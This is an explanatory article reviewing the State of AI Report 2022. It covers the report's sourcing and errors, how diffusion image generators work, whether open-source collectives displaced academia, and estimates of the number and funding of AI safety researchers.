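# The State of AI Report 2022: image generation, open-source AI groups, the count of safety researchers, and its predictions

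## What was the State of AI Report 2022, and how was it made?

The *State of AI Report* by Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth (2022) is a free deck of 114 slides about one year of work in artificial intelligence (AI). Benaich and Hogarth, two investors in London, published it on 11 October 2022, seven weeks before the company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. It was the fifth edition of a yearly series begun in 2018. Its five parts cover research, industry, politics, safety and predictions. The safety part was new that year, as Benaich pointed out in his newsletter, Air Street Press (2022).

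Benaich runs Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and life science companies, and has a doctorate in cancer research. Hogarth co-founded the investment firm Plural and was previously chief executive of Songkick, a concert service. For his master's project, he built a program that classified images of breast cancer biopsies. Two doctoral students were their research assistants. Othmane Sebbouh, from the École normale supérieure in Paris, was in his second year on the project. Nitarshan Rajkumar, from Cambridge, was new to it and helped particularly with AI safety. Six named reviewers, including Andrej Karpathy and Miles Brundage, read the deck critically.

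### Terms and main messages

A model is what a learning algorithm produces from data, in a process called training. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest models of 2022 had hundreds of billions of them. A large language model learns from text to predict what comes next, and its developers measure that text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model has open weights if its developers publish its parameters for anyone to download and run.

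The *State of AI Report 2022* defines "AI safety" narrowly, as the field that studies and tries to reduce the catastrophic risks that future AI could pose to humanity. AI alignment is the part of that field concerned with giving powerful systems the goals their makers intend, while capabilities research makes systems more able rather than safer. Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Benaich and Hogarth define as future machines that could match and then exceed human cognitive ability in all economically valuable tasks. In the next year's report, Benaich (2023) widened the definition of safety to include risks from "minor to catastrophic", so the safety sections of the two editions do not cover quite the same field.

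The launch post, *State of AI Report 2022* by Benaich and Hogarth (2022), opens with open-source AI. Small and previously unknown labs such as Stability AI and Midjourney had built image generators about as good as those of OpenAI and Google, which Benaich and Hogarth saw as a break with the assumption that the richest labs would keep producing the breakthroughs. Hardware remained concentrated, with researchers still relying overwhelmingly on Nvidia's chips. Elsewhere in the deck, they report that developers had trained language models on too little data for the models' size, and that the share of the largest AI experiments run by academics had fallen from about 60% to almost nothing in a decade. They cover advances in protein structure, mathematics and nuclear fusion, and warn that careless use of machine learning was producing scientific results that nobody could reproduce. The United States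 was paying companies to build chip factories at home and restricting sales of advanced chips to China. They also report that safety research was attracting more people and money, with an estimated 300 researchers in the field, but remained far behind capabilities research.

### How the authors worked

Benaich and Hogarth ask readers to treat the deck as "a compilation of the most interesting things we've seen", and they say little else about their method. They give no search terms or inclusion criteria, so the deck is a selection by two well-informed people and their assistants, without the safeguards of a systematic survey. In the newsletter, Benaich wrote of "the most important work" of the past twelve months, a stronger claim than the method supports. A development's absence from the deck is weak evidence that it was unimportant, and the number of slides on a subject mostly reflects how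 much it interested Benaich and Hogarth.

According to *AI's Year in Review*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the pair went through research papers, industry surveys, financial reports and funding news. The market value they give for ASML, a maker of chip-making equipment, dates from 3 October, so they were still collecting data shortly before release.

Most of the research and safety slides condense somebody else's paper, often carefully, into a headline, two or three sentences and a few bullet points. Slide 24 reports that Minerva, a Google language model, scored 50.3% on a test of mathematical problems. It also notes that automatic grading could check only the final answers and not the reasoning, which might inflate the score somewhat. Slide 37, about a Google system in which a language model chooses actions for a robot, gives separate success rates for planning (84%)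 and for carrying out the plan (74%), over 101 instructions.

The State of AI Report 2022 bases its investment slides, 70 to 80, on data from Dealroom, a company that keeps a database of startups and their funding. Its headline figure is that companies using AI would raise $70.9 billion in 2022, 36% less than the $111.4 billion they raised in 2021. They had raised only $47.5 billion when the report came out, and the rest is a projection to the end of the year. The data also covers firms with "AI-enabled" products as well as firms built around AI, so the most valuable private companies on slide 80 include two payments businesses and an online education platform. This makes the figures a reasonable guide to the direction of technology funding but a poor measure of how much money went into building AI models.

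The report also includes the team's own counts, whose results can depend on how the team classified items. Slide 99 compares funding for safety with funding for capabilities. According to a footnote, the team counted all venture funding for Anthropic, an AI developer with a large safety programme, as safety funding, and all venture funding for six other companies, including Stability AI and Hugging Face, as capabilities funding. Anthropic also builds large language models, so counting some of its funding under capabilities would have been equally defensible and would have made the safety total smaller.

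In the launch post, Benaich and Hogarth write that Chinese institutions have produced 4.5 times as many AI papers as American ones since 2010. The post omits a condition that they include on slide 49, which is that the ratio holds if one counts papers in a Chinese-language database, the China National Knowledge Infrastructure. Slide 48 shows American authors ahead for 2022. *AI's Year in Review* gives the figures as more than 10,000 American papers and fewer than 7,500 from China. The two slides cover different periods and different collections of papers, so they can both be right.

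The slides on chips need the same caution. Slide 52 shows that 78 times as many research papers use Nvidia's chips as use Google's. Benaich and Hogarth now warn on the official page, *State of AI Report 2022*, that this does not directly measure chips shipped or what runs inside private data centres.

### Conflicts of interest

Both authors state on slide 111 that they invest in or advise companies whose work the deck covers. Hogarth names two personal holdings, Anthropic and the European defence company Helsing. Benaich gives only the web address of his fund's portfolio, so readers have to look for those companies in the deck's more than one hundred slides themselves.

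These interests are relevant to several slides. Slides 100, 102 and 103 cover Anthropic's research. On slide 10, Benaich and Hogarth count one old prediction as correct because Anthropic had become a public benefit corporation, and another because Helsing had raised $100 million. They don't repeat the disclosure on any of these slides. However, on slide 9 they mark as wrong a 2021 prediction that Anthropic would publish work on the level of the best labs, which people promoting a holding would be unlikely to do.

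The declaration on the conflicts slide also leaves out Benaich's own project, Spinout.fyi, a database of the terms on which universities let researchers start companies. Slide 68 presents the database as a help to founders who negotiate with little information. Benaich's biography on slide 2 does show that he founded it.

The UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* shows that when Hogarth took a public post in June 2023, he also held shares in Stability AI, the alignment startup Conjecture and a third AI company, Lakera. Stability AI and Conjecture each have a favourable slide in the 2022 deck. If he already owned the shares in October 2022, the deck's declaration of interests was incomplete. The register has no purchase dates, so he may equally have bought them in the eight months between.

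### Small errors

Slide 26 is about Chinchilla, a language model that the AI lab DeepMind trained to test how best to use a fixed amount of computing power. DeepMind compared Chinchilla with its earlier, larger model, Gopher. The slide lists Gopher at 230 billion parameters, but slide 34 lists it at 280 billion.

The comparisons on slide 26 favour 280 billion parameters for Gopher over 230 billion. The report describes Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, as four times smaller than Gopher, and four times 70 is 280. It also states that the two models used the same computing budget. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Gopher on 300 billion, so Chinchilla's product is about 17% larger than Gopher's if Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and 42% larger if it had 230 billion.

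A bigger slip is on slide 21, about an OpenAI project that taught a model to play the video game Minecraft. OpenAI's researchers first collected 2,000 hours of video with a record of the players' key presses and mouse movements. They used it to train a labelling model, which infers what a player did at a given moment from the frames before and after it. The labelling model then labelled video that had no such record, and the researchers trained the playing model on the result. Benaich and Hogarth give the amount of this machine-labelled video as 70 hours, but the slide seems to have left out the word "thousand", since OpenAI's own figure appears to be 70,000. Labelling only 70 hours would have defeated the purpose, because it would have added just 3.5% to the video the researchers already had, whereas 70,000 hours is 35 times that amount.

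Other errors are smaller. The report lists BLOOM, an open language model, as having 176 billion parameters on slide 34 and 178 billion on slides 83 and 84. The headline of slide 90 gives $250 billion as the funding for American semiconductor research and production, but the text below it gives $53 billion and a tax credit. Four of the investment slides still carry the 2021 edition's footer. On slide 38, the authors write that newer designs had announced the "dawn" of an older type of image model, when they clearly mean "dusk".

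These look like typos and hasty mistakes in a deck that a small team finished within days of its release. None of them overturns the point of its slide. But two authors, two assistants and six reviewers missed the Gopher and Minecraft errors, so it is safer to take numbers from the original papers than from the deck.

### What the makers did next

Six months after the deck came out, Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, which Today in the Markets reposted. He described a dinner with AI researchers in February 2023 at which the concerns of several years' work "solidified into something unexpected: deep fear". As evidence of neglect, he cited the 2021 edition's count of fewer than 100 alignment researchers at the main AGI labs. He also proposed a thought experiment, "The Island", in which experts could try to build superhuman AI only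 inside one highly secure facility, every other attempt would be illegal, and nothing could be sold until it was provably safe. He modelled this on the strict regulation of experiments on dangerous viruses. The 2022 deck had made a similar comparison in its seventh prediction, that a politician would back regulating AGI labs like biosafety labs. Longreads (2023) called his perspective in the essay "frank and unexpectedly personal".

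On 18 June 2023 the British government announced Hogarth's appointment in a press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The taskforce was a new unit for AI safety research with an initial £100 million, and its chair reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Hogarth agreed to give up investments that fell within its work. Under the terms listed in the UK government's register, he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at their June 2023 prices, so he gained nothing from later rises, and arranged to take no personal profit from Stability AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and, in February 2025, the AI Security Institute. The institute's website still listed Hogarth as its chair in November 2026.

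Rajkumar also went into government. He was senior policy adviser to the technology secretary and co-founded the institute, according to *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, a biographical page from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that he left in August 2024 after two years, so he would have started close to the deck's publication. The timing matters a little for slide 96, whose headline credits the UK with "taking the lead" on catastrophic risks from AI. It is unclear whether Rajkumar had a government job, or the prospect of one, when the team wrote that slide. However, the slide consists almost entirely of quotations from the national AI strategy, which readers can check.

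From 2023, Benaich was the series' only named author, with a team from Air Street Capital that included Sebbouh, and the number of reviewers rose from six to 25. Benaich doesn't explain Hogarth's absence in the 2023 edition, but Hogarth had been in his government post for four months by then.

The UK government's own accounts do not support crediting the deck with any of Britain's AI policy, although two of its four makers were at the centre of that policy within a year or so. The government mentions the series once in its press release on Hogarth's appointment, as one of his credentials. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the AI Safety Institute, traced it to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The ministerial foreword to the government's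 *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) begins its account with the release of ChatGPT, described as "a Sputnik moment for humanity". British officials had also written about the long-term risk of misaligned AGI in the strategy of late 2021, about a year before Benaich and Hogarth quoted that strategy on slide 96.

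## What did it say about image generation and open-source groups, and has that held up?

The State of AI Report 2022 begins the research findings in its executive summary with diffusion models, which make an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. On slide 30, Benaich and Hogarth call them "the undisputable SOTA [state of the art] for text-to-image generation". Slides 30 to 33 cover image and video generators. Slides 82 to 85 cover what they call research collectives, loosely organised groups that build large models together outside universities and large companies. Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Stability AI released in August 2022, belongs to both subjects because it is a diffusion model and their most prominent example of what a collective could do.

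### How a diffusion model works

Researchers had known the idea since 2015, but Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, were the first to get high-quality images from it. Training starts with a real image, x_0, whose pixel values lie between −1 and 1. The training program mixes the image with random noise, ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here t is a step number from 1 to 1,000, and ε contains one random number for each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. ᾱ_t sets how much of the image remains, and it falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. With Ho and colleagues' settings, the original image has a weight of only about 0.006 at step 1,000, so the result is almost pure noise.

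At a step where ᾱ_t is 0.64, a pixel with the value 0.5 and a noise draw of −1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and estimates the noise. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the true noise, ε. Anyone who knows the noise can recover the image by rearranging the formula: (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5.

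To make a new image, the program starts from random noise at step 1,000 and works backwards:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) + σ_t · z

The network's noise estimate is ε_θ. α_t is slightly below 1 and belongs to a single step, and ᾱ_t is the product of all the α values up to step t. At each step, the program subtracts a small part of the estimated noise, rescales the result and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise, σ_t · z. It cannot jump straight to the finished image, because a very noisy input is compatible with many different images and the network's best single guess would be a blurry average of them.

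Ho and colleagues found that simplifying the training objective greatly improved image quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares statistical features of generated and real images. A lower FID is better. On a standard set of small photographs, the objective that follows from the theory gave an FID of 13.51. Dropping that objective's weights, so that every step counted equally, lowered the FID to 3.17.

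### The two improvements on slide 30

A 512 × 512 colour image is made up of 786,432 numbers, and a basic diffusion model has to process all of them at every step. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues reported in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) that training the most powerful of these models often took the equivalent of hundreds of days on one graphics chip, and that generating 50,000 images took about five days on one chip. They also observed that most of the information in a digital image is detail that people cannot perceive.

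They solved this by splitting the work between two networks. An autoencoder first learns to compress images into a smaller grid of numbers and to reconstruct them. The diffusion model then works only on the compressed grid, and the autoencoder turns the finished grid back into an image in a single pass. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* from CompVis, the university group behind the method, Stable Diffusion's autoencoder divides height and width by eight and keeps four numbers for each position. An image of 512 × 512 × 3 numbers becomes a grid of 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. The compression loses some detail, which CompVis lists among the model's limitations.

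The other improvement, classifier-free guidance, makes a model follow its instructions more closely. An earlier technique had used a separate image classifier to push each step towards the desired category. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, wanted to avoid the classifier, partly because the pushing resembled an attack designed to fool it. Since the usual quality scores also rely on classifiers, the technique might have been improving the scores more than the images. They trained one network to do two jobs by randomly deleting the label from some of the training examples, so that it learned to estimate noise both with and without a condition. At each step of generation the program runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

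ε = ε_uncond + w · (ε_cond − ε_uncond)

A weight w of 1 gives the ordinary conditional estimate, and larger weights strengthen the effect of the text. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a w that is lower by one. The form here matches the one Google used for its image generator Imagen.)

For the earlier noisy pixel of −0.2, the network might estimate the noise as −0.9 without the caption and −1.0 with it. At w = 7.5, the value in CompVis' example code, the guided estimate is then −0.9 + 7.5 × (−0.1) = −1.65. The implied clean pixel rises from 0.5 to (−0.2 + 0.6 × 1.65) / 0.8, or about 0.99. At w = 8 it would be 1.025, which is outside the permitted range.

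Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem when they built Imagen, which they describe in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. High weights made the images match the text better but also made them oversaturated and unnatural. To correct this, the researchers checked at each step how far the pixel values had gone out of range and scaled the whole image back into it.

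Slide 30 covers both improvements in one bullet, which mentions that guidance trades diversity for fidelity but not that it slows generation. Guidance runs the network twice per step instead of once, which offsets some of the time that compression saves.

### Was diffusion undisputed in 2022?

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Google researchers described Imagen a month later. Imagen makes a 64 × 64 image, which two more diffusion models enlarge to 1,024 × 1,024. It encodes the prompt with a language model trained only on text. Saharia and colleagues found that using a larger language model improved the images much more than using a larger image model did. On a standard set of captioned photographs, Imagen reached an FID of 7.27, against 10.39 for DALL-E 2 (lower is better). Raters asked to pick the more realistic of an Imagen picture and a real photograph chose Imagen's 39.5% of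 the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

In June another Google team did slightly better without diffusion. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presented Parti, which generates images roughly as a language model generates text. One network learns a vocabulary of 8,192 visual tokens and represents each 256 × 256 image as a sequence of 1,024 of them. A second network takes the prompt and predicts the image tokens one after another, or "autoregressively". The largest version, with 20 billion parameters, had an FID of 7.23.

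The scores differ by only 0.04, so diffusion had an equal, and "undisputable" was already too strong in October 2022. The difference does not show that Parti was better, especially as Saharia and colleagues warn that FID does not fully match what people perceive. Benaich and Hogarth cover Parti on the next slide and note that it could spell once it was large enough, but they give no scores for any of the systems. Diffusion was much further ahead among the generators that the public could use, since Google had released neither Imagen nor Parti.

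The State of AI Report 2022 also gives no measurements to support its claim that Stability AI and Midjourney had matched the established labs. Slide 32 has only example pictures. CompVis concede that Stable Diffusion could not render legible text and did poorly on prompts such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. The launch post's phrase "similar capability" seems fair for attractive pictures, but it seems to overstate how well the newer groups' models handled difficult prompts.

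Slide 33, on text-to-video, has held up better. Meta and Google had shown three systems within about a week, and Benaich and Hogarth saw this as the start of a race. They also noted that one of the three, Google's Phenaki, did not use diffusion.

### How the leading generators work now

OpenAI said in March 2025 that the image generator built into its GPT-4o model was autoregressive, unlike DALL-E 2. This was a return to the approach of the first DALL-E, which also predicted image tokens in sequence.

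There is little evidence about how the leading image generators of 2026 work. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 ranked first in mid-2026 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks systems by blind votes. Its lead of 74 points means voters would prefer it to the runner-up about 60% of the time. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) attributes GPT Image 2's success to a language model that plans the layout before drawing, and contrasts it with Google's Nano Banana models, which supposedly start predicting pixels immediately. The article gives no technical description from either company, so I would not put much weight on that contrast. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, from DeepLearning.AI, lists reasoning among the abilities of Google's model too, and reports that Google has not disclosed its architecture.

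These systems may still partly use diffusion, but outsiders cannot check. The claim on slide 30 was reasonable for 2022, if somewhat overstated, but the word "undisputable" is no longer defensible.

### Did collectives take over from universities?

On slide 82, Benaich and Hogarth report that the computing power behind the largest AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in a decade, doubling about every six and a half months. The same slide shows academics' share falling to almost none, but only for these largest projects, and universities may have produced as much research as ever on smaller models. Benaich and Hogarth had already written in the 2021 edition that academic groups were struggling to compete on computing resources, and that 88% of leading AI faculty had received funding from big technology companies.

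Slide 83 compares the American government's response with the work of the collectives. A federal task force on computing for researchers held a long series of meetings, and its final report was due in December 2022. EleutherAI, a volunteer group formed online in 2020, released a large text dataset and three increasingly large language models, ending with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. BigScience, a project led by the company Hugging Face, released the multilingual model BLOOM. Slide 84 states the conclusion in its title, "The baton is passing from academia to decentralized research collectives".

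The report's examples fit this conclusion poorly. Slide 84 also names GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which was more than six times the size of GPT-NeoX. A collaboration that included many academics trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that belongs to the French public research system, so a government supplied the computing power for one of the two main language models on the slide. EleutherAI was the purest case of a collective, but the slide reports that its core members had already left for OpenAI, Stability AI and Conjecture, which a former EleutherAI leader founded.

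Stable Diffusion depended even more on other people's research. Rombach and colleagues had developed its central method at universities in Munich and Heidelberg, and published it eight months before the release. The component that processes the prompt was OpenAI's CLIP, and the guidance technique came from Google. LAION, a German non-profit, had assembled the dataset of about five billion captioned images. Benaich and Hogarth acknowledge some of this on slide 85, where they say Stability AI supplied computing power to LAION and CompVis. Stability AI, a commercial startup that sold access to the model, contributed money and chips.

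Stability AI had about 4,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, but CompVis reports that training Stable Diffusion used only 256, for a total of 150,000 chip-hours. That is a little over 24 days if all 256 ran continuously. The deck's figure of less than $600,000 implies a price of under $4 per chip-hour. The $600,000 would cover the computing for the training runs, but probably not the salaries, the dataset or the years of research behind the method.

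Google did not use many more chips. Saharia and colleagues used 256 of Google's own chips to train Imagen's base model and 128 for the two enlarging models. In 2022 a startup could still afford to train a good image generator, but not one of the largest language models. The launch post describes the success of small labs as "a fundamental shift" in AI research as a whole, although the best evidence for it came from image generation, the cheaper field.

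### How long did the models stay closed?

Slides 34 to 36 carry the headlines "Closed for 14 months", "Closed for 15 months" and "Closed for 35 months". They refer to GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model), the first DALL-E, and AlphaFold (DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures). The slides do not state which open model ends each count, but the dates on the timelines suggest the models below.

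| Closed model | Count on the slide | Model that appears to end it | Other possible end points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, June 2020 | 14 months | GPT-J, placed at August 2021 | GPT-NeoX, 20 months; OPT, 23 months; BLOOM, 25 months |
| DALL-E, January 2021 | 15 months | DALL-E mini, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, 19 months |
| AlphaFold 1, August 2018 | 35 months | AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | OpenFold, 48 months |

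The 14-month count is based on treating GPT-J as a match for GPT-3, although GPT-J had 6 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 29 times as many. The first open model of GPT-3's size was OPT, which Meta released in May 2022, about 23 months after GPT-3. OPT is a poor example of the "community-driven" open sourcing the slide describes, because Meta is one of the largest technology companies in the world. Meta also gave the full-size model's weights only to researchers who applied for them. If "open" means that anyone can download the weights, BLOOM was first, after 25 months.

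Size is a crude measure, since DeepMind had shown with Chinchilla that a smaller model trained on more data could beat a larger one. Judging by performance instead gives an even later date. Benaich reports in the 2023 edition that Meta's LLaMA models outperformed the original GPT-3. They came out in February 2023, 32 months after GPT-3, and reached the public because somebody leaked the weights.

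The State of AI Report 2022 counts the time from DALL-E to a much weaker imitation. The four months between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion would have supported its argument better, because many people found those two models comparable.

The AlphaFold count has a different problem, which is that DeepMind itself did much of the opening by publishing AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021. A university laboratory released RoseTTAFold the same month. Benaich and Hogarth had written in 2021 that the laboratory built it about half a year after DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2. Counting from that presentation gives a delay of roughly seven months instead of 35.

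A note on slide 36 warns that the open models are "not necessarily replicas". The slides support the general point that outsiders were producing open counterparts to famous models within one to three years. The exact gaps in months depend on choices the report doesn't explain, and the choice for GPT-3 makes the community look faster than it was.

### Open models after 2022

A year later, the evidence was much less favourable to open models. Benaich wrote in the 2023 edition that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had revealed a "capabilities chasm" between proprietary models and the best open ones. Open models were catching up faster with older proprietary models. LLaMA 2, released in July 2023, was competitive with ChatGPT on most tasks except programming. But most of the notable open models in that edition came from companies and a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates,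 with EleutherAI's Pythia as an exception. After universities lost the lead in large models, the collectives held it only briefly.

EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in 2023 and concentrated on studying models and publishing datasets. LAION withdrew its five-billion-image dataset in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to child abuse images in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March 2024, and new investors rescued the company a few months later. Rombach and several colleagues left to found Black Forest Labs, which published open-weight image models.

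Neither Stability AI nor Midjourney had a model in Artificial Analysis' top five in mid-2026. OpenAI had two, and Google, Nvidia and HiDream had one each. HiDream is a young Chinese company, so a small lab could still compete. Microsoft took second place on a rival ranking in August, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026).

Chinese developers now make the best open-weight language models, which are some months behind the strongest closed ones. An early sign of this was GLM-130B, which Benaich and Hogarth covered in a single bullet point on slide 84. Zhipu AI, a company that grew out of the Tsinghua research group that built GLM-130B, later released a series of open GLM models.

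## How many people did the report say were working on AI safety, and was it right?

Benaich and Hogarth write on slide 98 of the 2022 deck that "an estimated 300 researchers" work full-time on AI safety. This was about right, since the better estimates from the same months range from 300 to 400, with wide margins of error. But the launch post misdescribes whom the number covers, and its comparison with the year before is not valid.

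### Why 100 to 300 is not a growth rate

In the launch post, Benaich and Hogarth write that 300 safety researchers were working "at large AI labs", compared with under 100 in the previous year's report. The two numbers cover different people, so they don't show that the labs' safety teams tripled in a year.

For the 2021 edition, Benaich, Hogarth and their team found fewer than 100 people working on long-term AI alignment at seven organisations, some of them academic. They left out safety work on nearer-term problems and everyone at other organisations. Their executive summary gives a separate figure of fewer than 50 for the major AI labs. The 2022 figure of 300 covers all of AI safety worldwide. The method probably changed too, because the 2021 slides credit "primary research by State of AI team" and slide 98 of the 2022 report has no such credit.

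The large labs cannot have employed all 300. Two weeks before the deck came out, McAleese (2022) estimated how many people worked at each organisation in the field, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. He estimated 20 technical safety researchers at DeepMind, 20 at OpenAI and 15 at Anthropic, plus 10 people on policy and governance at both DeepMind and OpenAI. That makes 75 in total, and the upper ends of his ranges add up to only 190.

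His figure of 55 technical researchers at these labs is not far above the "fewer than 50" of 2021, although he had little information about Anthropic. More of the growth was elsewhere, as six of the technical organisations on his list had started in 2022 and together employed about 40 people. He estimated from the organisations' founding dates and sizes that the number of technical researchers had been rising by about 28% a year, far less than tripling.

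### Where the 300 came from

The text of slide 98 gives no source for the number, which could have come from any of three people who had published an estimate of 300 by early October 2022.

Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, made the first estimate in August. He estimated that 300 people worldwide were working directly on reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,500. About two-thirds did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, policy and advocacy.

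McAleese published his count on 28 September. He used staff pages, lists of authors, LinkedIn and questions to employees, and corrected the results as readers commented. One reader pointed out that he was double-counting many authors on the Alignment Forum, a research website, who also worked at organisations on his list. He then looked up each author. His tables now give 277 technical researchers and 86 others, which he rounds to 300 and 100. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, commented that he had also settled on 300 technical researchers, and that this was more likely too high than too low.

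The words "researchers" and "full-time" on slide 98 are closest to McAleese's wording, but that doesn't prove the figure of 300 came from him. His list of earlier estimates also includes a "presentation" that put the field at fewer than 100 people in 2021, very probably the previous State of AI report. If Benaich and Hogarth did take the 300 from him, they were comparing it with their own earlier figure, which he had already listed alongside it.

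The agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hilton, who spent three or four hours on his estimate, relied on AI Watch, a public database of people in the field. One of McAleese's readers said that Todd had cited the database too, and found that it lacked Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center and several well-known researchers.

In December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its figure to 400 after about two days' work, and explained the method in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*. The new figure combines three estimates of full-time equivalents, so that two people working half-time count as one:

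| Basis of the estimate | Technical research | Governance and strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Staff listed in AI Watch | 196 | 151 |
| An earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, with a share of academic research | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's tables, slightly adjusted | 267 | 81 |

80,000 Hours took the geometric mean of each column (the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together). This gives about 312 technical researchers and 107 others, or 419 in total. An ordinary average would have given 458, because the high estimate of 580 would have counted for more. The published 90% range is 200 to 1,000. The published figure rose by a third in four months, from 300 to 400, but 80,000 Hours attributes the change to a better estimate, not to growth.

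On this evidence, 300 was a good estimate for technical researchers and somewhat low for the whole field. Benaich and Hogarth add that the wider field of AI was "orders of magnitude" larger, but that depends on who counts as an AI researcher. Todd had estimated that there were more than 100,000 capabilities researchers, or over 300 for each safety researcher. McAleese thought the number was far lower, because he would count only people who advance the state of the art.

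### The count since 2022

McAleese repeated his count in September 2025 and found about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in other safety work. He had counted 300 and 100 three years earlier, so the technical field had grown by 26% a year, the other work by 71% and the total by 40%.

The 71% greatly overstates growth, because McAleese's second list was broader. He added the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 people each, though both existed in 2022 and he had left them out then. He also raised his count for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence from 4 people to 25. A member of its staff replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

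The technical figure is more reliable, but it overcounts in some places and undercounts in others. McAleese entered one organisation twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. He also listed 10 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where one of its researchers counted about 18, and he missed many Chinese groups. The same researcher's more basic objection was that the count covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Plenty of academics do similar work without using the label.

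In 2022, a reader of the 80,000 Hours estimate had similarly complained that many researchers did work technically indistinguishable from that of people "directly" addressing existential risk. The reader said that leaving them out could foster an us-against-them attitude. These counts also omit most support staff, whose number 80,000 Hours put at about 800 with very little confidence, and people still in training. One estimate from spring 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships that year, about twice McAleese's total for the whole field.

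There was still no comparable headcount for 2026. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours now estimates that "only a few thousand people" work on the most important challenges from AI. That is a broader group than the one it counted in 2022, so the two figures do not give a growth rate either. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year. Not all of them are researchers, but the number of people working on safety has probably not caught up with the number working on capabilities.

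### Who paid for safety research?

On slide 99, Benaich and Hogarth report that safety funding was rising quickly but was still below what DeepMind spent on its operations in 2018. They counted all of Anthropic's fundraising as safety funding, which greatly increased the total. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and another $580 million in April 2022, while Hilton estimated that the whole world spent around $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020.

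The slide lists two main donors: Dustin Moskovitz, through Open Philanthropy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, through the FTX Foundation. FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, one month after the report came out. The team that ran his Future Fund had resigned the day before and warned that the fund would probably not honour many of its grants. Organisations that had counted on the grants had to look for other donors, and the bankruptcy estate later asked some of them to return money they had received.

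Bankman-Fried contributed more to the slide's total than his place among the philanthropists suggests, because he and his companies had also supplied about $500 million of Anthropic's 2022 round, roughly 70% of everything Anthropic had raised. Anthropic kept that money, and the estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The deck's eighth prediction was that dedicated alignment organisations would receive more than $100 million in the next year, but within weeks Bankman-Fried, one of the most likely funders, could no longer contribute.

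The field kept growing after the collapse, as McAleese's later count shows, but the collapse left it more dependent on one donor. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Between 30 and 60 grantmakers give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and some say they leave promising projects unfunded because they lack the staff to assess them. Slide 99's method would now give a meaningless answer, because Anthropic raised $13 billion in one round in September 2025 and spends much of its money on building more capable models.

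### Did AI researchers become more concerned?

Slide 97 is titled "AI researchers increasingly believe that AI safety is a serious concern". Its first evidence is a survey of machine learning researchers in which 69% wanted society to give AI safety a higher priority. A year earlier, Benaich and Hogarth had reported 68%.

The two figures come from different surveys. In the earlier one, a team from Cornell, Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania questioned 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The team defined AI safety broadly, as making sure that people deploy AI in ways that do not harm humanity. The 69% appears to come from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which also approached conference authors and received 738 responses. Even if both samples were random, each percentage would have a margin of error of three or four points, so a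 one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Concern had increased before that. In a 2016 survey, only 49% of respondents wanted safety to be a higher priority. But the 2021 deck already included that comparison, and slide 97 adds no evidence that concern was still rising.

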